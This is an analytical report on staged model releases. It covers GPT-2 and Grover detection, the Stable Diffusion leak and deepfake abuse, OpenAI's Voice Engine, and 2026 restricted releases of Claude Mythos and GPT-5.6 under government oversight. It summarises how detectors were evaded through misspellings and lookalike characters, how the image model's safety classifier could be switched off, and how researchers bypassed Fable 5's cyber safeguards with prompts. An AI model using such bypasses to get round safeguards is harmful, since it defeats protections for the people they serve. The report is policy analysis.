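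In another test, they reversed the meaning of statements in New York Times articles by adding or removing words such as "not". The detector was 53% accurate after two changes and only 65% accurate after ten. But after they fine-tuned it to recognise machine writing, it was 95% accurate at identifying articles in which GPT-2 had added one sentence to about 500 words by a journalist. The detector could pick up a single synthetic sentence, but the true and false sentences were too similar in style for it to tell apart.

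Zellers and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They acknowledged that their detectors relied on patterns in the wording rather than evidence, and that some websites already published truthful news written by software. They recommended that platforms scan news articles automatically, as YouTube scans videos for pornography, but keep people involved in the decisions. On their project page, *Grover* (2019), they also warned that the model was "not a panacea" and might do worse in practice.

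Schuster and colleagues recommended checking claims against outside sources and using signals such as who spreads a story, neither of which requires access to a generator. Their objection implies that releasing a generator can help defenders find out where a text came from, but not whether it is true.

### What replaced Grover

Researchers soon moved to detectors based on RoBERTa. *G3Detector* (2023) attributes the change to the finding that a detector made for one generator may not work on another. But Jawahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a RoBERTa detector caught 97% of synthetic texts, but only 23% after the attacker added deliberate misspellings and under 1% after the attacker replaced some letters with similar-looking characters. Neither attack requires any knowledge of machine learning.

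Grover's developers last updated its code in May 2023. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) mentions Grover as an early step towards today's detectors. It still credits Grover with showing that the best generators are also the best detectors, and doesn't mention OpenAI's contrary result.

Commercial detectors and general-purpose language models now do the job that Grover was meant to do, and the best of them did equally well in the comparison by Desai and colleagues. In that sense strong generators are again strong detectors, but this time they recognise text from many models without fine-tuning. Researchers still need a generator's weights to test how well a detector works after an attacker has fine-tuned that generator.

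## Stable Diffusion and Voice Engine: a leaked image model and a withheld voice model

OpenAI shared the full GPT-2 with four partners before publishing it, and Grover's team gave its largest model to more than 30 research teams. In August 2022, Stability AI gave its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to more than a thousand researchers, and somebody leaked it before the planned public release. OpenAI's Voice Engine can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI previewed it with a few partners in March 2024 and never opened it to the public.

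### How Stable Diffusion leaked

Stable Diffusion makes an image from a written description. Models of this type learn to remove random noise from pictures, so they can start from pure noise and gradually turn it into an image that matches the description. Stable Diffusion needed less than 10 gigabytes of memory on a consumer graphics card, so people could use the weights without access to a laboratory's computers.

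Stability AI planned the release in steps. It began with a test version on its own servers, where more than 10,000 people were making 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. It then offered the weights to researchers who applied for them through Hugging Face. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), published on 18 August, put their number at just over a thousand. The public release followed on 22 August, according to PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022).

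Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. The testers used the model through Stability AI's servers and never had the weights, so the leak probably came from someone with research access. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the resulting abuse to 17 August, when users of the anonymous forum 4chan made pornographic fakes of celebrities. If the leak happened that day, hosted access began around 5 August, and the weights became public after 12 days instead of the planned 17.

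The leak therefore shortened Stability AI's delay by about five days. Even the full 17 days would have been very short, since Solaiman estimates that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. GPT-2's effective delay was about 190 days. Stability AI also held back very little during the research stage. Its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes the public version as the researchers' version with a few extra training steps, whereas OpenAI's first public GPT-2 was 8% of the full model's size.

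### Safeguards that users could remove

Stability AI included two main safeguards in the public release. A licence made users responsible for ethical and legal use and required them to pass the same terms on to others. A classifier, included by default, removed unwanted images. Solaiman cites a finding that the classifier mostly blocked sexual images and let violence and gore through.

The developers' instructions, copied on Hugging Face, show that both safeguards, the classifier and an invisible watermark, were in the accompanying program that produced the images, not in the weights. A user could switch off the classifier by editing that program, or run the weights with a different program. People who took the leaked weights also avoided the licence and the application process, but Stability AI dropped the application process for everyone five days later and had no practical way to enforce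 the licence on other people's computers.

The public release therefore mattered much more than the leak. Stability AI could not withdraw the weights afterwards, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that deleting a model from a hosting site stops many casual users.

OpenAI released a similar image generator, DALL-E 2, in April 2022 but ran it only on its own servers. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked requests that contained explicit terms or celebrities' names, scanned the results and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit images past these controls, but the paper found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on web images that included pornography and child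 sexual abuse material, and did not report testing whether people could use the model to make sexual images of real people.

DALL-E 2 also shows the limits of one developer's restraint. OpenAI never published the model's weights, but about four months after its release anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a comparable generator from another developer. OpenAI's controls continued to prevent abuse of DALL-E 2, but people who wanted sexual deepfakes used Stable Diffusion instead.

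### Sexual deepfakes of real people

At first most of the abuse involved celebrities, because the original model could draw only people who appeared often in its training data. A fine-tuning method released in September 2022 let users teach the model a new face from a handful of pictures, and other developers soon added simpler interfaces and versions specialised in explicit images. Sites that "undress" people in photographs packaged these tools for customers with no technical skill. The research company Graphika, cited in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 such providers in September 2023.

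*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share fine-tuned image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and one user had uploaded 975 of them. The researchers then hand-labelled a smaller set of models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, a rival open-weight generator. Of the 2,083 that imitated an identifiable person, 96% imitated women.

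Not all of these models were for sexual images. Only 14.5% of the Civitai models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had a more explicit tag. But Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide what their models were for. Download counts also don't show how many images each user made.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 41 days of posts, from January to March 2026, on a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual images of someone in a photograph. They identified 15,902 images and 8,203 videos as sexual deepfakes. A commercial detector that also guesses which generator made an item attributed about 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux. It attributed two-thirds of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video generator from the Chinese company Alibaba.

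Those attributions are estimates. The most common Stable Diffusion model on the board was SDXL, which Stability AI released in July 2023, so the 2022 leak can't explain much of what people were posting in 2026. Stability AI's decisions to publish the weights of the original model and later versions explain much more.

In the same data, 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities. Cui and colleagues compare this with 4.7% in earlier research and conclude that the abuse has moved from public figures to people the users know. Such a shift is plausible because current generators need only one photograph, but the comparison probably overstates it. MrDeepFakes, a major site in the earlier research, allowed only celebrities as targets, while the 4chan board has no such rule. The program that identified celebrities was also only 88% accurate on a test of 100 images.

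Reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children that involved generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. They cover written material such as grooming guides as well as images, and do not identify the generators used. They are evidence of a growing problem, but do not establish Stable Diffusion's share of it.

### Filtering the training data, and deleting models afterwards

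Stability AI accidentally provided a rough test of another safeguard, filtering adult content out of training data, when it released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Users complained that the model was bad at generating nudity and celebrities, and the company's later model SDXL was again popular for sexual images. Stability AI did not disclose how much sexual material SDXL's training data contained. *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted the fine-tuned versions of each model on Civitai.

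| Version | First released | Sexual variants on Civitai | Sexual variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August 2022 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | November 2022 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | 19,015 | 69 |

The number of sexual variants fell by a factor of about 200 between the first two versions. But the ratios in the last column imply that the number of other variants also fell, from about 76,000 to about 930, a factor of roughly 80. Most of the drop therefore came from people ignoring version 2. Some did so because of the filtering, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* acknowledges that changes to the model's design and the community's preferences may have contributed. Anyone who disliked version 2 could also go back to version 1, which was still available.

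The results would probably have been different if Stability AI had filtered the training data for its first release. Users could still have fine-tuned the model on pornography, but they would have had to add an ability that the actual release already had. Filtering also has to be thorough. Alibaba reported in a single sentence that it had filtered inappropriate material from Wan's training data, but Wan still became the main generator of sexual videos.

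Removing models after release has worked badly. In May 2025, under pressure from new laws and payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Cui and colleagues found that nearly all the explicit models shared on the 4chan board came through a single archive site. The original host had deleted 63% of the models on that site at least once, but people could still download them.

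*Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that new safeguards still help when unsafe models already exist, because the extra effort of getting around them deters some abusers, even if others get through. This argument is reasonable, especially for video, where each new generation of models is much better than the last. It is weaker for still images, because the older models are already good enough for abuse.

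Keeping the weights private does not prevent abuse if the developer permits it. In late December 2025, people used the image editor of Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexual images of real people, at a peak of 7,751 an hour. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is far more than the 24,105 items on the 4chan board in 41 days, though the Grok estimate may include milder images. A hosted service can reach many more people than a model released as weights. But xAI could change Grok for all its users at once, which Stability AI could no longer do with Stable Diffusion.

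### Voice Engine and its partners

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022. The model learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict how a speaker would say a given text. To copy a new voice, a user supplies a 15-second sample and the words to say. Because the model needs no further training, it is easier to misuse than the image models that people fine-tuned on a particular face.

OpenAI withheld only Voice Engine's ability to copy a voice of the customer's choice. Its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explains that the company used the model in September 2023 to give ChatGPT a voice, and in November 2023 to offer programmers six preset voices, all based on professional actors. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in progressively larger versions, but it staged Voice Engine by function. This approach lets a developer sell the harmless uses of a model while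 it decides about the others.

In late 2023 OpenAI began testing custom voices from Voice Engine with a small group of partners. *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (OpenAI, 2024) describes the tests. Age of Learning, an education company, used the model to record material for children who could not read well. HeyGen translated videos while keeping the speaker's voice, and Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in Swahili and other languages. Livox offered distinctive voices to people who can't speak. Doctors at the Lifespan health system in the United States used a recording from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour.

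OpenAI set rules for these partners:

- They could not impersonate anyone without consent or a legal right to do so.
- They needed explicit, informed consent from the person whose voice they copied.
- They could not let their own users create voices.
- They had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated.

OpenAI also watermarked the audio to trace recordings back to Voice Engine, and monitored how the partners used the model. These controls are much stronger than Stability AI's because the model stayed on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI said any wide release should include a check that speakers are knowingly adding their own voices, and a "no-go voice list" to block imitations of prominent people.

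The partners named in the announcement were looking for good uses of the technology. None was a bank, a telephone company or a maker of detectors, although OpenAI said it was also consulting governments, the media and other groups. The tests could show whether consent rules worked with well-behaved customers, but they gave no practice with the model to the people who would have to stop voice fraud.

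### From Voice Engine to Custom Voices

In June 2024 OpenAI said that Voice Engine was still not widely available and that its next model, GPT-4o, would speak only in preset voices. The new audio models it released for programmers in 2025 were also limited to preset voices. The Decoder thought GPT-4o had replaced Voice Engine by then, and OpenAI's *Introducing our next generation audio models* said the company was exploring ways to let customers bring their own voices safely.

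OpenAI later introduced a successor called Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access in December 2025, but only for "eligible customers", who had to contact OpenAI's sales staff. That restriction was still in place in late 2026. OpenAI now requires a recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent in one of 16 languages, and a sample of up to 60 seconds in the same voice. Each organisation can make at most 20 such voices. All of OpenAI's API customers can create a new voice from a written description, but they may not ask for an imitation of a named person.

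The consent recording does roughly what OpenAI proposed in March 2024. It should stop a customer from uploading a clip of a politician's speech, since the politician is unlikely to have read out the consent sentence. It may not stop someone who has cloned the politician's voice with another company's tool and uses the clone to read the sentence. Approving each customer is probably the stronger protection.

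### What the delay achieved for voice cloning

OpenAI offered Custom Voices more widely about three years after the first version of Voice Engine, and the general public still cannot use its models to copy a voice from a recording. Meanwhile, other companies released their own voice-cloning tools. ElevenLabs opened a test version of its service in January 2023, and a year later investors valued the company at $1.1 billion, according to Entrepreneur. In the autumn of 2023, the start-up Coqui published the weights of XTTS, a model that copies a voice from a few seconds of speech.

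If these were good enough replacements, the effective delay was only a few months for hosted voice cloning and less than a year for weights, and both delays ended before OpenAI announced Voice Engine in March 2024. OpenAI's model may have sounded better, in which case the delay was longer for uses that need a very convincing voice, though a fraudster calling a frightened parent on a poor telephone line probably does not need the best voice available.

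The restriction still had some value because it kept voice cloning out of widely used products such as ChatGPT, where people who would never have looked for a specialist tool could have tried it. It also meant that OpenAI's model was unlikely to be behind the early scandals. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that used a rival's technology to imitate President Biden's voice and urge them not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, before OpenAI's public preview began, this abuse prompted US regulators to make AI-generated voices in automated calls illegal, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* notes.

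OpenAI hoped the preview would also serve as a warning. It called for banks to stop using customers' voices to confirm their identity, governments to explore policies to protect people's voices, the public to learn what AI can do, and the industry to speed up work on tracing where recordings and videos come from. OpenAI could contribute directly to the last two. It had been showing the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, several months before the public learned of it.

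The request to banks was the most specific of the four and the easiest to check. Banks could meet it by changing how customers log in, without a better detector or a new law. In July 2025, 16 months after the preview, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a customer's voice as enough proof of identity to move large sums of money.

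## Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6: release to vetted partners in 2026

In 2026 the main reason for releasing a language model in stages is fear of cyberattacks, whereas in 2019 it was fear of fake news. The latest models can find vulnerabilities, software flaws that let an intruder break into a computer or stop it working. A delay helps defenders more against this threat than against cloned voices because, as Shevlane and Dafoe argued, software companies can usually repair a flaw for every user at once. A company with early access to such a model can find and repair flaws in its own code before attackers have the model.

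### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, to give the software industry time to prepare. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that although Mythos was a general-purpose model, it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

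The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It looked for partners whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is sensible when only a few hundred organisations can have access, since one repair to widely used software protects everybody who runs it. But it does little to help a hospital or town council protect its own systems, and Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools.

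Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now slowed defenders more than finding them did. The figure of 10,000 therefore shows how much work the partners had discovered, but little about how much safer their customers had become.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor, Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for such a release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch, and had set the classifiers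 to block many requests that were probably harmless.

### The 30 days in the June executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer could then give the government early access to such a model and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it next.

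The order counts the government's 30 days of access back from when developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". TechCentral, which carried a Reuters story, describes this correctly, but other press accounts differ. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* describes up to 30 days of vetting before public release, and NDTV Profit refers only to release in general.

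As written, the order puts the government's period of up to 30 days before the partner preview and doesn't limit how long the preview lasts. If the 30 days came before public release instead, the preview could take place during them, and the public could wait less. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and then held a 13-day preview, the length planned for GPT-5.6, would take about six weeks to release its model publicly.

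So that defenders could use the time, Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. He ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing repairs. These measures were aimed at the organisations that Anthropic had mostly left out when choosing partners.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that Trump had shortened the government's window from the 90 days in an earlier draft. Companies still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory, although the order expressly does not authorise requiring a licence before a model's release. Ten days later the Commerce Department demanded a licence under a different law.

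### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. They applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everybody three days after releasing them.

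Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Rep. Liccardo's office told him in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) that this appeared to be a significant new use of export law, with consequences for the whole AI industry.

Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. The model then identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic repeated the test on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried wrote an equivalent demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic added in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow bypasses of this kind. It argued that developers could hardly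 release anything new if the government held them all to the same standard.

Officials described the order as a judgement about risk, and Fortune (2026) reported that they feared users could circumvent the model's security guardrails. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member of Congress asked him whether a complaint from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. He would not confirm or deny the complaint, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own assessment. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law did not require them to. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also thought Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning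 seriously.

A reasonable argument supports the officials' position. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, only the safeguards kept the public from using the abilities Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. Even a bypass with a harmless result shows that the safeguards have holes, and the next might have a worse result. But Lutnick's letter did not make this argument, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge it.

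Security experts were mostly unconvinced. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. Stamos could not speak for the whole industry, but his technical conclusion matched Anthropic's tests, which anyone with access to the other models and Amazon's report could repeat.

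Government officials had also tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to Anthropic cited by the Miami Herald. If so, the review meant to settle before launch whether the model could be released gave the company certainty for only three days.

On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order to let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with organisations on an approved list and with its own foreign employees, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day after 19 days offline. Anthropic said Amazon's technique had given attackers nothing new, but the returned model included a new classifier that blocked it in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

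Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, and started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way of rating bypasses. Their draft rates a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily someone could discover it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first criterion.

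### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. There were about 20, and OpenAI did not publish their names. It planned a general release within weeks, and a notice on its forum, *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, set the date for 9 July.

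OpenAI had judged that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, fell below its threshold for critical cyber risk. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still cited uncertainty about how people might combine Sol with other tools as a reason for a phased release. It also hoped to learn how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work, which a preview with real customers can show better than a laboratory test.

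OpenAI went along with the government process because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release. But it said it did not want this to become the "long-term default", because such a process kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people defending computer systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote on X that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

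The government's role in choosing OpenAI's partners is not entirely clear. OpenAI wrote only that it had told officials which partners were participating, but NDTV Profit and the Los Angeles Times reported that the government had approved them. Altman's complaint fits the press reports better.

### Differences from the release of GPT-2

| | GPT-2 in 2019 | Mythos and GPT-5.6 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
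| What changed at each stage | The size of the public model | Who could use the model |
| How people got access | By downloading the weights | Through servers that the developer could shut off |
| Early recipients of the full model | Four academic institutions | About 50 organisations for Mythos Preview, then about 150 more; about 20 for GPT-5.6 |
| Who chose them | OpenAI | The developer, with the government involved from June |
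| Time from announcement to general release | 264 days | 63 days from Mythos Preview to Fable 5; 13 days planned for GPT-5.6 |

Releasing smaller versions of a model first gives everyone early access, but those versions may not predict how the larger ones behave. OpenAI's detectors, for example, failed on larger GPT-2 models. Giving the strongest model to a few defenders first lets them prepare against it directly, while everyone else has to wait or rely on them. This approach works better for software flaws than for synthetic media, because a small number of companies maintain the software that most people use.

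Hosting also gave governments a power they could not have had over GPT-2, because nobody could have recalled its downloaded copies after November 2019. In June 2026 a single letter to one company ended access to a model worldwide in an evening. Solaiman had described the developer's control over its servers as a safeguard against malicious users, but that control also made it easy for a government to cut off everybody else.

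As with GPT-2, the length of the head start depended on competitors. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had one sooner. 80 days after Anthropic's April announcement, it reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests skill at exploiting software flaws. But OpenAI also vetted its first customers and built safeguards into the model, so Sol helped attackers much less than a downloadable equivalent would have. If the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured for cyber capabilities also applied to Mythos Preview, open weights of similar ability would have been expected in October or November 2026.

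### Who chooses the early recipients

In 2019 critics objected that OpenAI alone decided who could study GPT-2. Government involvement makes such decisions depend less on one company's interests but introduces political ones. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when Lutnick sent his letter. The Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety objections to some uses of AI in war, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. This does not prove that politics influenced the order, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when an official gives no reasons.

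Nationality also became a criterion for access. Anthropic had chosen Glasswing partners in more than 15 countries based on how important their software was, but the organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American. A flaw in a widely used program is just as dangerous when a foreign company maintains the software, and Americans may depend on that program too.

A 2022 proposal from Stanford University called for a neutral board to choose who gets early access. The board could publish its criteria and apply them to every developer. It might have avoided both problems of June 2026, when a commercial developer chose among its own customers and a minister could strike names off a list at will. Software security would be a good field to try this in, because the board could measure how many people depend on a piece of software.

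A board would still depend on developers to hand over models, or on a law requiring them to. It would also need to know how dangerous a model was, and under the June order the government's main tests are classified. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who wants mandatory testing by the NSA, argued in November that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His objection does not rule out a board, because choosing recipients takes less secret knowledge than testing a model for attacks, but board members would probably need clearances. The board would also have to work fast, since two weeks spent considering applications would have used up the whole GPT-5.6 preview.

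Most objections in Congress concerned procedure. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. On 3 August Sen. Adam Schiff and four other Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their warning that an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" would encourage companies to adopt Chinese open-weight models instead. By then the White House had finished on time the framework Trump ordered in June, but had not published it.

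### The autumn releases and the MONITOR Act

Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement in the autumn. It limited Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations, and in November it released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Applicants go through a verification programme for either cybersecurity or the life sciences. Approved security teams can also get advanced cyber abilities on less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 5.5.

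OpenAI eventually gave everyone the full GPT-2, but this vetted access has no promised final stage, and ordinary Fable users have no date on which the safeguards will be removed. The safeguards also matter more with each generation. On a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% with its safeguards switched off, above the 78.3% of Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%. Anthropic's less restricted models therefore already have abilities that it recently reserved for vetted organisations, and a successful bypass would expose more than it would have in June.

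Government policy remained mostly voluntary. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relied largely on measures such as safety audits (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Trump called the principles "morally binding". Schiff replied in October that companies could not police themselves because there was too much profit at stake and too much of a collective action problem (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

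Schiff, who had chaired the 2019 House hearing on deepfakes, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The bill would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system and could block dangerous models, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. States could keep their own stronger laws.

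Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. That fairly describes June 2026, when one company needed a licence and another waited for approval of its customers, though Trump's order disclaims any power to require licences. The bill would meet Anthropic's demand for a process set out in law, but it would make permanent the kind of wait that OpenAI accepted only as a temporary step. It also mainly governs whether a developer may release a model, so a regulator could approve every release without deciding who should get access first.

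Of two rival bills, the FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but sets no binding federal safety standards, while the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Gottheimer's bill, introduced on 10 November with a Republican colleague, would require the NSA to review a model for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, but could also release it if the government missed its deadline. That exception protects developers from an indefinite delay but risks letting a dangerous model through if the agency is understaffed.

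Schiff had also proposed a bill in July that would let AI companies coordinate on delaying or limiting the release of high-risk models if they gave written notice. Sen. Schiff's office (2026) compared the bill to an existing law under which companies share information about cyber threats. Coordination would reduce the pressure on a cautious company to release a model because a competitor is about to. Neither coordination nor an American licence would bind a foreign developer that publishes its weights.

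Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and some Republicans also want limits on AI development. But the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which proposals could end up in a final law, and Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

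## The 2019 proposal that platforms and newsrooms share models privately

In written evidence to the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives on 13 June 2019, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, suggested that social media platforms and news organisations might develop the capacity to "privately train and share large discriminators and generators with each other" (Clark, 2019, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). He thought that by sharing both generators and discriminators, which are detectors, these organisations could learn together what synthetic media could do and prepare for its misuse. The organisations that received Claude Mythos early in 2026 had a similar head start, which they used to find and repair flaws in software.

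Clark's one-sentence proposal appears under the heading "Large Models with Staged Release", although the platforms and newsrooms would not release anything to the public. They would train models and exchange them with one another. This is closer to the partnerships through which OpenAI was beginning to share its larger GPT-2 models, except that OpenAI supplied the models and decided who got them.

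### Clark's other suggestions

Clark expected the problem to get worse. He thought that few technical remedies worked alone, and that people would have to distrust digital media unless a trustworthy source vouched for it. Two of his suggestions for platforms followed from this. Under "Verified Human", a platform would confirm that a clip had come straight from a phone's sensors, and would visibly mark clips of unknown origin. Under "Verified Image", editing software would log the changes made to a picture or video. Both would help people recognise genuine recordings, while shared generators and detectors would help with the many items without such records.

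Clark also urged platforms to combine detectors with information about the uploader, because fooling several systems is harder than fooling one. In a footnote he warned that publicly labeling a clip as fake could help forgers improve their work, and he left it to security experts to decide how much platforms should disclose. The same risk is a reason to keep detectors private as well as generators. Clark knew that better detectors could lead to better generators, and he wanted research into whether detectors could keep an advantage in the long run.

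Clark wanted the government to provide public education, steady research funding, standard measurements of progress in synthetic media, and competitions that would encourage companies to share their tools openly. The Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition that began later in 2019, used pooled sample videos instead of shared models. Clark had also asked people in the field for ideas and received 25 replies. The common themes he listed include watermarks and shared systems for authenticating recordings, but not sharing generators, so that idea probably came from him or his colleagues.

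### What the committee heard

According to the committee's transcript, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, 2019), Clark described a narrower version of the proposal in his opening statement. He suggested that large technology platforms develop and share tools for detecting malicious synthetic media, working together privately as they already did to exchange intelligence about cyber threats. He left out generators and did not name news organisations. Nobody discussed the full proposal at the hearing.

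The comparison with cyber threats fits the narrower version of the proposal better. A company can warn others about a piece of malware by describing how to recognise it, without handing over a working copy, whereas sharing a generator's weights gives others the model the company is worried about.

Other witnesses gave reasons to share, but disagreed with Clark about doing so privately. Clint Watts, who studied influence operations at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, said that people who make deepfakes will go to whichever platform lets them post, and that the fakes spread from there. If he was right, a scheme limited to the largest companies would still let deepfakes in through the weakest platforms. David Doermann, who until the previous year had run Media Forensics, a detection programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, complained that many detection technologies stayed in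 laboratories and were not shared or used at scale. He wanted the press to have the same tools as the platforms.

But Doermann wanted to share them openly. When Rep. Chris Stewart asked whether the algorithms behind deepfakes should be open source, Doermann said his programme had deliberately published its work, since adversaries would learn these techniques anyway and the public needed the tools. No one at the hearing compared this answer with Clark's call for private cooperation.

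Doermann had the better argument about face-swapped video. He told the committee that a high school student with a gaming computer could train a deepfake system overnight using free software, and Clark had easily found such tools online while preparing his testimony, so there was little left to keep secret. Private sharing makes sense for a generator that is better than anything the public can get, as the full GPT-2 was in June 2019.

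Much of the hearing concerned a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, that had received millions of views on Facebook. Neither approach would have caught it, because it was made with ordinary editing and the detectors would have been trained on the output of generative models.

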